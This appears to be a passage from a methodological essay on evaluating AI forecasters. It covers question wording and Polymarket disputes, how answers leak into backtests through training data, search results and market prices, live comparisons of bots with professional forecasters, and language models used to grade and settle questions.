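*Between 22 May and 30 June 2025, Kyiv time, will Volodymyr Zelenskyy appear in public wearing a jacket and trousers of the same cloth, a collared shirt and a tie? The grader will use photographs published by Reuters or the Associated Press by 7 July. If no photograph clearly shows all four items together, the question resolves no.*

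This wording leaves little to argue about, and with the NATO outfit the question resolves to no. But few people cared about the tie. Zelenskyy had worn military-style clothing since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and the interesting question was whether he would return to ordinary formal dress. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 60% chance of that, but only a 15% chance of a matching set with a tie. The more precise question would collect only the 15% estimate.

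A second rewrite could leave the definition to journalists by resolving yes if two named news organizations call the outfit a suit in their own words. This test is closer to how people use the term, and the question might well have resolved yes under it. But forecasters would also have to predict which words editors will choose, and traders would have a reason to lobby those editors.

An evaluator can recover some of the lost relevance by asking several narrow questions about the same event, such as one about the tie, one about the matching set and one about military clothing. The outcomes are closely related, though, so three such questions provide less evidence about calibration than three unrelated ones.

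### Predicting disputes from the rules

If bad wording caused most disputes, a careful reader should be able to pick out the risky questions in advance. Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could do this. They used the 558 formally disputed events among the 140,582 in Polymarket's records up to 27 October 2025. The disputed events had a combined trading volume of about $972 million, and roughly two thirds concerned sports, politics or cryptocurrency.

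The researchers set aside nine disputed and three undisputed events as examples for the prompt. They mixed the other 549 disputed events with 549 randomly chosen undisputed ones, so guessing would be right half the time. They then gave four models only the rules and timestamps and had them predict which events would end in a dispute.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of disputed events flagged |
|---|---|---|
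| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 54% | 34% |
| Qwen Max | 47% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 26% |

Even the best result has little practical use. The published figures imply that Claude flagged 34% of the disputed events but also about 20% of the undisputed ones. If one market in 320 ends in a dispute, as in the larger dataset below, only about one in 190 flagged markets would be disputed.

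GPT-4o's score of 40% on 1,098 events is too far below chance to be bad luck. It flagged undisputed events more often than disputed ones, so it was responding to something in the rules, but in the wrong direction.

Wen and colleagues conclude that clear wording does not play a decisive role, and that disputes mostly come from events themselves, such as conflicting reports or late confirmation. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, give reason to doubt the claim about wording. Of the 529,408 Polymarket markets with a usable dispute record, 1,634 (0.31%) were disputed. A simple statistical model trained on information available at listing could rank a disputed market above an undisputed one 78% of the time, but it couldn't pick out individual cases. Reviewing the riskiest 5% of markets would catch 27% of the disputes, and about 98% of the reviewed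 markets would not be disputed.

Mahrous and Di Pietro then compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones that had the same topic, quarter and type of source. The odds of a dispute were 23% higher for each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules (95% interval 14% to 34%). In a separate comparison, the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for markets with no identifiable source as for those settled from an automatic data feed.

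Mahrous and Di Pietro's result for edge cases is less intuitive. Markets whose rules covered at least one contingency, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, but among those markets, the ones that covered more contingencies had lower odds. They attribute the higher odds to people writing these clauses when they expect trouble. This might also explain GPT-4o's score, if the model treated careful drafting as a sign of safety. None of these comparisons proves that better drafting prevents disputes, because writers choose the wording and the subject together. They do suggest checking first for hard-to-read rules, missing sources, and rules that cover only one edge case when the writer could have thought of several.

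### What agreement with a vote proves

Models did much better at settling disputes than at predicting them. Wen and colleagues had five models search the web and apply the rules to the 259 disputed markets that had reached a final resolution. They asked each model three times and used its majority answer.

| Model | Agreement with final result | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
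| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

These figures could look better than they are for two reasons. The prompt told the models to use only information from before the final decision, but nothing enforced this, so a model may have read the result. Wen and colleagues don't report how often a program that always answered no would have agreed. If 80% of the disputed markets resolved no, such a program would have beaten both versions of GPT-4o.

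Some of the 259 cases probably never reached a vote, because Wen and colleagues required only one dispute and a vote takes two. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, a reconstruction of Polymarket's adjudication records, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes, of which only 253 concerned a second or later round. In many of the other cases, somebody proposed an outcome again after the first dispute and nobody objected.

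Where token holders did vote, their verdict may not be the right answer. Osipovich and Kessler, writing for the Wall Street Journal, note that nothing prevents token holders from voting on bets in which they have a stake. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarizes the newspaper's analysis of blockchain data:

- at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts;
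- in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome;
- in most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

Barron's found conflicts more often. Devor reports that in 36 of 50 randomly chosen votes (72%), some voters had live bets on the market being decided, and that in every case they voted the way they had bet. Sampling error can't explain the gap between that and the other newspaper's one in five, so the two newspapers probably counted different things.

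Voting in line with a bet does not prove that the bet determined the vote. Someone who honestly reads the rules as requiring a no will bet on no and vote no. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes did not change any result, and Polymarket argues that voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake. But the majority decides which side loses. *Guessing Is Not Judging*, by the Oxford legal scholars Hochgürtel and Eidenmueller (2026), argues that such systems reward voters for predicting the majority and not for finding the best-justified answer. If voters expect most of the others to share a mistaken reading, they can protect their stake by voting for it too.

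Voters also follow the platform's guidance. In the Trump–Xi market, the odds of yes rose as high as 96.5% after a voter with roughly a tenth of the votes announced a yes vote. Then Polymarket published its note about credible reporting, dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved no. A language model that finds such a note before the vote can match the result by following the note, without judging the facts.

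Agreement puts only a loose limit on accuracy. If a model agrees with the final results on 90% of yes-or-no questions, its accuracy can differ from theirs by at most ten percentage points. If the results are right 95% of the time, the model is right at least 85% of the time. If they are right 75% of the time, it could be right anywhere from 65% to 85% of the time. Since nobody has measured how often the disputed results are right, the 88 to 90% in the table shows mainly that models can reproduce what the system decides. Testing whether the models are right would require experts with no stake in the outcome to resolve the same disputes without seeing the votes.

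### Rules that change after listing

Forecasters may answer a question before its rules are final. Nechepurenko examined 185,550 Polymarket questions through November 2025 and found 1,549 clarifications by question creators, affecting 1,350 questions. Some questions went through several rounds of adjudication, so he paired each clarification with every round it concerned, which gave 1,711 pairs. In 83% of the pairs, the clarification came after the question had gone to the adjudication system but before anyone had proposed an outcome. On the newer routes, questions go to that system when they are listed. In 51 pairs, the clarification came after the round had settled.

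Fewer than 1% of questions received a clarification, but these are likely to be the ones where interpretation matters most. An evaluator who copies questions from a platform should save the rules in force at the time of each forecast. Suppose a model's 20 May forecast of 80% on the Strategy question assumes that the trade date counts. Under the 1 June note, it would be scored as a forecast about disclosure, which the model never made. The evaluator can resolve the question under the saved rules or void it, but should not score the old forecast under the new rules.

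Nechepurenko also compared first proposals with final results. On Polymarket's newest adjudication route, they matched in 99.8 to 99.9% of settled cases from September to November 2025. Nearly all of this agreement follows from the procedure, because an unchallenged proposal automatically becomes the final result. The study doesn't test whether the outcomes were right, and the records don't show when outside sources published the answers.

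### What to fix before the outcome is known

No set of rules covers everything, so the evaluator should also decide in advance how the grader will handle gaps.

One choice is whether to follow the wording of the rules or their purpose. In 2023, Polymarket ran a market on whether searchers would find the missing submersible Titan. They found pieces of it on the ocean floor. According to DL News, the fine print said that pieces without the passenger cabin would not count, yet the voters sided with those who had bet that it would be found. For scoring forecasts, the wording is the better default wherever the rules address the case, because every forecaster can read it and reach the same verdict, even if that verdict is sometimes odd, as with the late government website. The purpose can decide cases that the rules don't mention, provided the writer stated it in the question.

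The conditions for voiding a question also need to be explicit, for example if the source has closed or if two named sources still disagree a month after the deadline. A grader should apply them without knowing who forecast what. Half-and-half outcomes, which Polymarket's contracts allow, should also void the question, because otherwise anyone who forecast 50% would get a perfect score.

Someone then has to make the final decision. Kalshi makes it itself, and Polymarket leaves disputed cases to its voters. An evaluator can do better than either by naming a person who has no stake in the scores and does not see the forecasts, which rules out authors who grade their own predictions.

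If the grader is a language model, the evaluator can also fix the model and the prompt. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford who works with a16z's research lab, proposes this in the a16z crypto article. A contract's creator would record on a blockchain the exact version of the model that will judge it, the prompt and the sources the model may consult. Traders could inspect these before betting, and nobody could change them later. Hall expects such a judge to be harder to bribe than a committee, but accepts that it can misread an article or invent a fact, and that someone could plant false stories in its sources.

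*Evidence Markets* (2026) describes a related academic design in which a language model judges evidence that participants submit, and others can stake money to dispute its judgment. The paper calls the model a central point of failure. However, the design concerns the value of evidence, and in markets that an outside event settles, the evidence does not help decide the outcome. The paper therefore does not test Hall's proposal.

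A version number and a prompt don't fully determine the verdict. GPT-4o gave the same answer three times in only 64% of the disputes that Wen and colleagues studied, so the evaluator must also specify the number of runs and how to combine their answers. Search results change from day to day, so it helps to save the pages the judge reads. A company may also withdraw a model before a long question closes. The evaluator can prepare for this by using a saved copy of a model with downloadable weights or by naming a successor in advance.

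Hall argues that the judge need only be predictable, because traders can allow for its known habits in their prices. That is enough for a fair bet, but an evaluator who wants to measure how well a model forecasts events also needs correct verdicts. Otherwise the score partly measures how well the model predicts the judge. Before publishing a question, the evaluator can write a few imaginary outcomes, including near misses such as the waiting list, and have the judge resolve each one several times. If the verdicts differ from run to run, or from what the evaluator intended, the question can be reworded. FutureSearch has automated part of this work by using language models to check draft questions for ambiguity.

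## Keeping the answer away from the forecaster

A well-worded question still produces a misleading score if the forecaster already knows the answer. The grader has to look up what happened, usually in evidence published after the event, while the forecaster should have only what people knew beforehand. In a live test, the forecaster can't look up the outcome because it doesn't exist yet. In a backtest, the answer is already on the web and perhaps in the model's training data, so the evaluator has to keep it from the forecaster.

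Leakage is hard to see in the scores. Suppose a model forecasts 70% on events that happen 70% of the time, which gives an average Brier score of 0.21. If it finds the answers to one question in ten and forecasts 0% or 100% on those questions, the average falls to 0.189. The calibration table stays perfect, because every event forecast at 100% happens, no event forecast at 0% does, and the rest still happen 70% of the time.

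### What the model learned in training

Developers publish training cutoffs to tell users how recent a model's knowledge is, not to guarantee that it knows nothing later. Paleka and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model answered that it had no record of a meeting, but when they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This doesn't prove that the model had later knowledge, because in October the press was already discussing a November visit, and the model could have guessed the day.

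A model can also receive newer information after its main training run, for example through people's ratings of its answers or the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

A model's training data can't contain anything from after its release date. An evaluator who uses the stated training cutoff instead can leave a gap of a few months after it, as Paleka and colleagues suggest. Either approach leaves few usable questions for the newest models, which people most want to test. Comparing several models is harder still, because every question has to come after the latest of their cutoffs.

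One shortcut is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by telling nine models to use only what people knew before 1 January 2023. They used 477 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments, of which 201 had resolved before the earliest model's training cutoff and 276 after the latest.

Without the instruction, the models scored much better on the earlier questions, whose answers they had probably seen, than on the later ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap. If a model scored 0.10 on the earlier questions and 0.20 on the later ones, for example, the instruction would move the first score to 0.148, leaving an unearned advantage of 0.052, or 52% of the original gap. The instruction worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where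 it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

The later questions might have been harder. To check, the researchers compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, which had training data from that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so it isn't a better forecaster in general. The comparison covers only two models, but the difference on the 2024 questions is large, about eleven times the gap that Bosse and colleagues measured between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini.

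Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. More than 98% of the written reasoning mentioned nothing from after the set date, yet the gap remained. It was larger for models trained to reason at length (0.097) than for the others (0.067).

### Search results from after the cutoff

Most forecasting systems search the web, and most backtests rely on the search engine's date filter to hide later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they searched Google for pages from before the question opened. A language model rated about 100 pages per question for information from after that date. They repeated the test on DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions.

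| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with a page that at least strongly hinted at the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with a page that revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which produced the ratings, matched human annotators exactly on 76% of 134 pages, though most disagreements were between neighboring ratings.

Later information got through in several ways. One question, with a cutoff in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a "related articles" box about a launch in December 2023. For a question about NATO, a page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A CNN timeline of conflict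 between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war, and that absence answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages (0.244) and barely better than always answering 50%. With only pages that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it, it scored 0.108.

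An ordinary backtest would probably gain less, because the researchers chose questions whose answers Google had returned, and they removed the clean pages that would normally appear alongside those answers. But if the full gain applied only to the 41% of questions with a revealing page on Google, the average over the whole set would still fall by about 0.055.

A search engine can reveal what happened after the cutoff even when it returns only pages from before it, because it ranks those pages using present-day knowledge. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

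Deleting the leaked pages creates another, smaller bias. An article that was later updated may have originally pointed to the wrong outcome. A forecaster at the time would have read that original version, so a model that isn't given it has an easier task.

### Questions that give away their own answers

In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Paleka and colleagues point out that a backtest in 2025 could include this question, since the answer was by then known to be no. But a model that knows the year is 2025 can infer the answer without knowing anything about her health. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died.

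The same thing happens on a larger scale when an evaluator keeps only questions that have resolved. Suppose 100 questions ask whether various events will happen by 2036. Ten of the events have happened, and the other 90 questions are still open. A backtest on the resolved questions then contains only the ten that resolved yes, and a model that answers 99% every time gets a nearly perfect score.

Paleka and colleagues looked for questions of this kind in older datasets. In one, with questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, at least 3.8% needed no forecasting. In another, with questions that resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%. Newer benchmarks may have higher or lower shares.

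Questions written from news reports after the event have a different weakness, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset consists of questions this specific, though they call the judgment subjective. They also found that even weak classifiers could get over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right by exploiting such patterns. Newspapers also write little about companies that have closed, so a backtest will seldom include a question about next year's revenue where the answer is zero.

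A sound rule is to use a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed any of its possible answers by now. For questions with a deadline, that means selecting them by deadline rather than by whether they have resolved. None of the 100 questions about 2036 would qualify.

### Copying people and markets

Many benchmark questions come from platforms where people have already forecast them. A model that finds those forecasts can score well by repeating them. This makes a comparison between the model and the crowd circular, although it isn't leakage if the forecasts were public before the model made its own.

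ForecastBench, a live benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how large the effect can be. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. Each market question comes with the platform's price or crowd forecast from ten days before the forecasts are due. According to the benchmark's managers, quoted in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the figures in its prompt, and 26 of 122 were identical to them. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, so it has an interest in how AI forecasts compare with theirs.

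*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get on ForecastBench by copying the market price. ForecastBench's index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for question difficulty, so always answering 50% scores about 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. On market questions, the institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 when they weren't shown the market price and 68.1 when they were. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

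Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. This is a demanding standard, because the prompts showed a price ten days older. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries also did no better than they would have by copying the older price. The human superforecasters had the price too, and some referred to it in their explanations.

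An evaluator can publish the copier's score next to the others, or run each model with and without the price. Metaculus takes a stricter approach in FutureEval, its series of live tournaments for AI forecasters, by hiding its human professionals' forecasts from the bots.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Live forecasting | Other people's forecasts | Weeks or months of waiting, and no repeat with later models |
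| Frozen archive | Training data, wrongly dated articles | Less evidence than on the open web |
| Date filter plus a content check | Training data, a small share of search results | Loss of legitimate evidence |
| Dating each claim | Knowledge that the model doesn't mention | More computation, slightly lower accuracy |
| Simulated worlds | Very little | Results may not carry over to real events |

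Live forecasting is the only remedy that completely keeps real outcomes from the forecaster, but it is slow. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it adds a new system to its main leaderboard. FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament ran from January to mid-April, and *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), Metaculus' analysis of the results, came out in September. A model released in October could not take the same test because the answers were already public.

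**Frozen archives.** A stored collection of dated documents lets later models face the same evidence. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built one from 18.8 million news articles and paired it with 1,568 resolved Polymarket events. A model forecasts each event on several dates and can search only articles dated up to then. Search tools improved the Brier score of all 12 models tested. With them, the average score also improved as events unfolded, from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last. (Most of these events have more than two possible outcomes, so the scores are not comparable with those for yes-or-no questions.)

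The archive excludes later information only if its dates are correct. Ye and colleagues use the date in an article's metadata if there is one, and otherwise the date a program copied the page. Metadata can be wrong, as the NATO page shows. Using the copying date for every article would be safer, because a copy can't contain anything written after it was made, but some articles would then appear a few days late.

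The choice of events also depended partly on their outcomes. Ye and colleagues dropped events if the market was already nearly certain of the outcome that occurred, but would have kept an event if the market was nearly certain and wrong. This filter makes the market look worse than it was, but the market still beat every model, scoring 0.498 against 0.546 for the best model (lower is better).

**Filters with measured leakage.** *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) lets the forecaster search the live web but adds a second check to the date filter. Another language model reads each search result and removes it if it contains information from after the cutoff. This model isn't given the question or the answer, so it can't remove a result merely for pointing to the right outcome.

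To measure the remaining leaks, the researchers had GPT 6.1 Sol examine 10,000 results that the filter had kept. It flagged 137 (1.37%), and people confirmed that all of them were leaks. People also checked 1,000 of the unflagged results and found no leaks, which by the rule of three puts the leak rate among unflagged results below about 0.3%. The total leak rate is therefore unlikely to be much above 1.7%.

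That is a rate per search result, and a model reads several results for each question. Each attempt could retrieve up to about 20 results, and in a separate experiment the filter kept roughly 40%. If a model reads eight results and leaks are spread evenly, about one attempt in ten includes a leaked result, though many leaked results won't reveal the answer. The cutoff date itself can also be too late. The researchers set it one day before each question's recorded resolution date, but for a question about a race in Monaco, a report of the race was dated the same day as the cutoff.

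In the separate experiment, four models answered the same 300 questions, scored from 0 to 100 with more weight on harder types of question. Search with both checks raised their scores by 11 to 19 points over no search, and removing the content check added another 13 to 16 points. All 27 model configurations in the main benchmark fell within a range of 11 points, so the choice of filter can matter more than the choice of model. Some of the extra gain comes from legitimate material that the content check also removes, such as published schedules for future events.

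An evaluator can also check whether the reasoning behind a forecast uses information from after the cutoff. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) break a model's explanation into single claims and find out when each became public. They then weight each claim by its Shapley value, the average change in the forecast from adding that claim to different combinations of the others. This gives the share of the influential reasoning that comes from after the cutoff.

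Across three models, the leaked share was 1.0% to 5.2% with only a date instruction, on questions from before the models' training cutoffs. Adding date-filtered search raised it to 4.7% to 13.1%. Zhang and colleagues then removed the leaked claims and had the model search again and base its final forecast only on claims that had passed. Compared with date-filtered search alone, this cut the leaked share by 83% to 89% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points, measured as 100 minus 100 times the Brier score.

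Performance may have dropped only slightly because the leaked claims contributed little, or because the models kept using knowledge that they didn't write down. The second explanation is a real possibility, because Li and colleagues found leakage even when the written reasoning showed none, and the model that produces the final forecast still has what it learned in training. Dating each claim is therefore better for finding leaks than for proving that there are none.

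**Simulated worlds.** In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by asking about events in newly generated worlds. They run a city-building game, a strategy game or an epidemic model up to some point, describe the situation to the forecaster, and ask what will happen next. The program then continues from the same point 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a disaster strikes the city in 30 of those runs, the true probability of a disaster is about 3%.

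This also removes most of the grader's work, because the program records what happened. The evaluator can score a forecast by its squared difference from the true probability, so the score doesn't depend on the luck of a single outcome. Rare events also become easy to study. In the city game, they had an average probability of 1.5%, but the 24 models' average forecasts for them ranged from 5% to 30%.

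It is less certain that success in these worlds predicts success in the real one. Scores correlated at 0.90 with FutureEval's, but they also closely followed general measures of model ability. Once Lee and colleagues controlled for general ability, the remaining relationship was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One error did appear in both settings. At the longest horizon in the strategy game, results exceeded the models' 75th-percentile forecasts 56% of the time, when the rate should have been at most 25%. The models made the same error when forecasting historical measles cases in the United States.

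### Parity in backtests and in live tests

El Lahib and colleagues list *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, a 2024 technical report from the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, among the studies that relied on date-filtered search or publication dates to keep later information out. In the third quarter of that year, Metaculus began comparing a team of the best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, on questions that nobody could yet answer. Wilson (2026) gives the scores so far in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

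| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Significant lead for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the live results, the Pros led clearly in three of the first four seasons, and the bots came close only in 2026. A reader who took the 2024 report's title at face value would have expected the bots to be at least competitive. The results do not strictly refute the report, because it compared its system with the Metaculus crowd and not with selected professionals.

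The summer difference of 0.26 points is far too small to show that either team is better (p = 0.935), but it doesn't prove that they are equal. The spring result, from 99 questions, had a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a modest lead for either team. Four of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in the summer.

Results on ForecastBench have moved in the same direction. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still outperformed the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI's system led, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Dominus reports that on 11 August,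 Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6.

In April the superforecasters scored 80.3 on the same index, ahead of the best AI system at 75.8. Their forecasts hadn't changed since then, but their score fell because the index's scale depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, which had become harder. Cassi's system beat the market's Brier score by 0.022 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017, with widely overlapping intervals. This supports parity but not a lead for the AI.

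The human forecasts in the ForecastBench comparison are also old. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that every claim of parity compares improving systems with this fixed record. The institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

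FutureEval doesn't have this weakness, because its Pros answer the same new questions as the bots each season. Results from the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete directly, also suggest that the two perform about equally well. In August, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places. In November, Alexander (2026) went further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The FutureEval results better support the claim that AI forecasters equal top humans than the claim that they beat them.

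Backtests can also make models look worse than they are. In Forecast-Dojo, all 12 models clearly trailed the market, while Cassi's system on ForecastBench at least matched it. The two tests used different questions and systems, and ForecastBench entrants can see a market price. But Cassi's system could also search the current web, while the models in Forecast-Dojo had only a news archive. An evaluator reporting a backtest should therefore describe what evidence the model could reach as well as how the test kept the answer out.

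## Letting a language model settle yes-or-no questions

A language model that grades a yes-or-no question receives the question and its resolution criteria, but not the forecasts. It searches for evidence of what happened, compares that evidence with the criteria, and returns yes, no or void.

For the launch to a waiting list, the model would open the company's release notes, find the entry for 28 June and check it against the rule about who must have access. If the rule excludes access by invitation, the verdict is no. If the company has deleted its release notes and the fallback news agencies don't settle the question, the verdict is void.

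### How FutureSearch wrote and settled its questions

Bosse and colleagues automated question writing as well as grading. They began with 2,000 news articles and 500 written explanations of company revenue forecasts. An agent with web search drew several rough questions from each text, 14,073 in all. Another agent then added definitions, exact dates and a source. The researchers advised this second agent to replace a vague event with a measurable part of it. For example, a question about war between China and Taiwan could ask whether either side would fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours.

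Three more agents rated each question's quality, its ambiguity, and whether another agent could resolve it. The ambiguity check covered definitions, time zones, exact thresholds, and technicalities that could lead to an outcome against the spirit of the question. It also included an estimate of whether ten people who read the question and its source would broadly agree on the answer. A question needed the top rating on all three checks to be kept. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine.

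Outside experts accepted 75.2% of a sample of 149 questions, called 16.8% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

Three Gemini 3 Pro agents graded the questions and disagreed on 131 (8.7%). Two of the agents had identical prompts but still disagreed with each other on 70 questions. At least one of the two must have been wrong each time, so their average error rate was at least 2.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 then reviewed the disputed questions and agreed with the Gemini majority 74% of the time, so it changed only about 2% of all verdicts.

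An expert then resolved a random sample of 100 questions, and the system's verdict was wrong on four of them. It had resolved one question yes that should have been no, one no that should have been yes, and had given a yes or no on two that the expert voided. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate at 4.9% rather than 4% because their method initially treats every possible rate as equally likely, which gives (4 + 1) / (100 + 2). The 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, or from about one error in 60 questions to one in ten. Even a 4% error rate can make a good forecaster look overconfident, as the earlier example of random errors showed.

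The strict filter probably helped the grader, because a question passed the last check only if the checking agent estimated a better than 95% chance that an agent could resolve it. An evaluator who takes questions from elsewhere should not count on the same accuracy.

The expert voided three of the 100 questions, which by the same method gives an estimate of 3.9% for the whole set. According to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, Metaculus voids roughly 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems. The lower rate is weak evidence that the automated questions are better written, because the interval around 3.9% runs from 1.1% to 8.4% and so includes the Metaculus figure. FutureSearch's questions also stayed open for about three months at most, which left little time for a source to disappear or an assumption to fail.

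### Voting among models

The obvious way to reduce grading errors is to have several different models vote. Kota (2026) tested this in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, using 1,189 Kalshi questions from markets that closed in May 2025 or later. (An oracle here is whatever tells a betting platform how an event turned out.) The three models were DeepSeek-V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a small OpenAI model, named as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text but GPT-4o in its results tables. Each model received the same search results and answered yes or no, with a confidence between 0 and 1.

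| Method | Verdicts that matched Kalshi's |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.2% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Debate, then a vote | 76.1% |

A program that always answered no would have scored 59%.

If three models are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote should be right about 91% of the time. In Kota's test, the majority vote beat the best single model by only half a percentage point, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. Llama was wrong on 19% of all questions, but on 77% of those that DeepSeek got wrong. Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025), in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, had already doubted that consensus would remove bias, because language models increasingly share training data. The models in Kota's test also shared search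 results, so if the search missed an article, all three models lacked it. Part of the overlap in their errors therefore comes from the search rather than the models.

Weighting the votes by confidence changed the verdict on eight questions, seven of them for the better, but that could be chance (p = 0.07). Kota calls the improvement over the best single model (12 questions out of 1,189) statistically significant, but the published tests compare only the voting and debating systems with one another.

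### Why debate didn't help

In the debate, each model first answered alone, then read the other two models' answers and reasoning, and could revise its own answer before a final vote. This did about seven percentage points worse than voting without debate. Kota attributes the drop to confident but mistaken models persuading correct ones to change their answers.

The record of revisions doesn't support that explanation. The models gave 3,567 first-round answers and changed only 88. Of those changes, 45 turned a right answer into a wrong one and 43 did the reverse, a net loss of two right answers. But the debating system got about 80 more questions wrong than the simple majority vote.

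Most of the damage must therefore have happened before the models read each other's reasoning. Undoing the revisions gives each model's accuracy in the first round:

| Model | Answering alone, no debate planned | First round of the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 82.3% | about 75% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek | 82.4% | about 76% | 76.7% |
| Llama | 81.2% | about 76% | 76.4% |

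The first round of the debate was supposed to be the same task as answering alone, but Kota used a different prompt for it. Only the debate prompt told the models to decide "based only on the evidence provided", which may have led them to answer "no" more often when the search results contained little evidence. This explanation is a guess, because Kota didn't compare the two prompts without a debate. A fair test of debate would have to use the same prompt in both conditions.

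The revisions show that debate didn't help here, though it did little harm. When a model changed its answer, it was about as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Kota contrasts this with earlier work on arithmetic, where debate among three models raised accuracy from about 70% to 95%. A model can check each step of another's arithmetic. Whether an event happened depends on evidence, and none of the three models could add any because they had all read the same articles. Models that searched separately might have had more evidence to share, but Kota didn't test that.

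### The evidence a grader can reach

FutureSearch reports an error rate of about 5%, and Kota reports 17% for a majority vote. The difference is too large to be chance, since the upper end of FutureSearch's interval is 9.8%. It has several likely causes.

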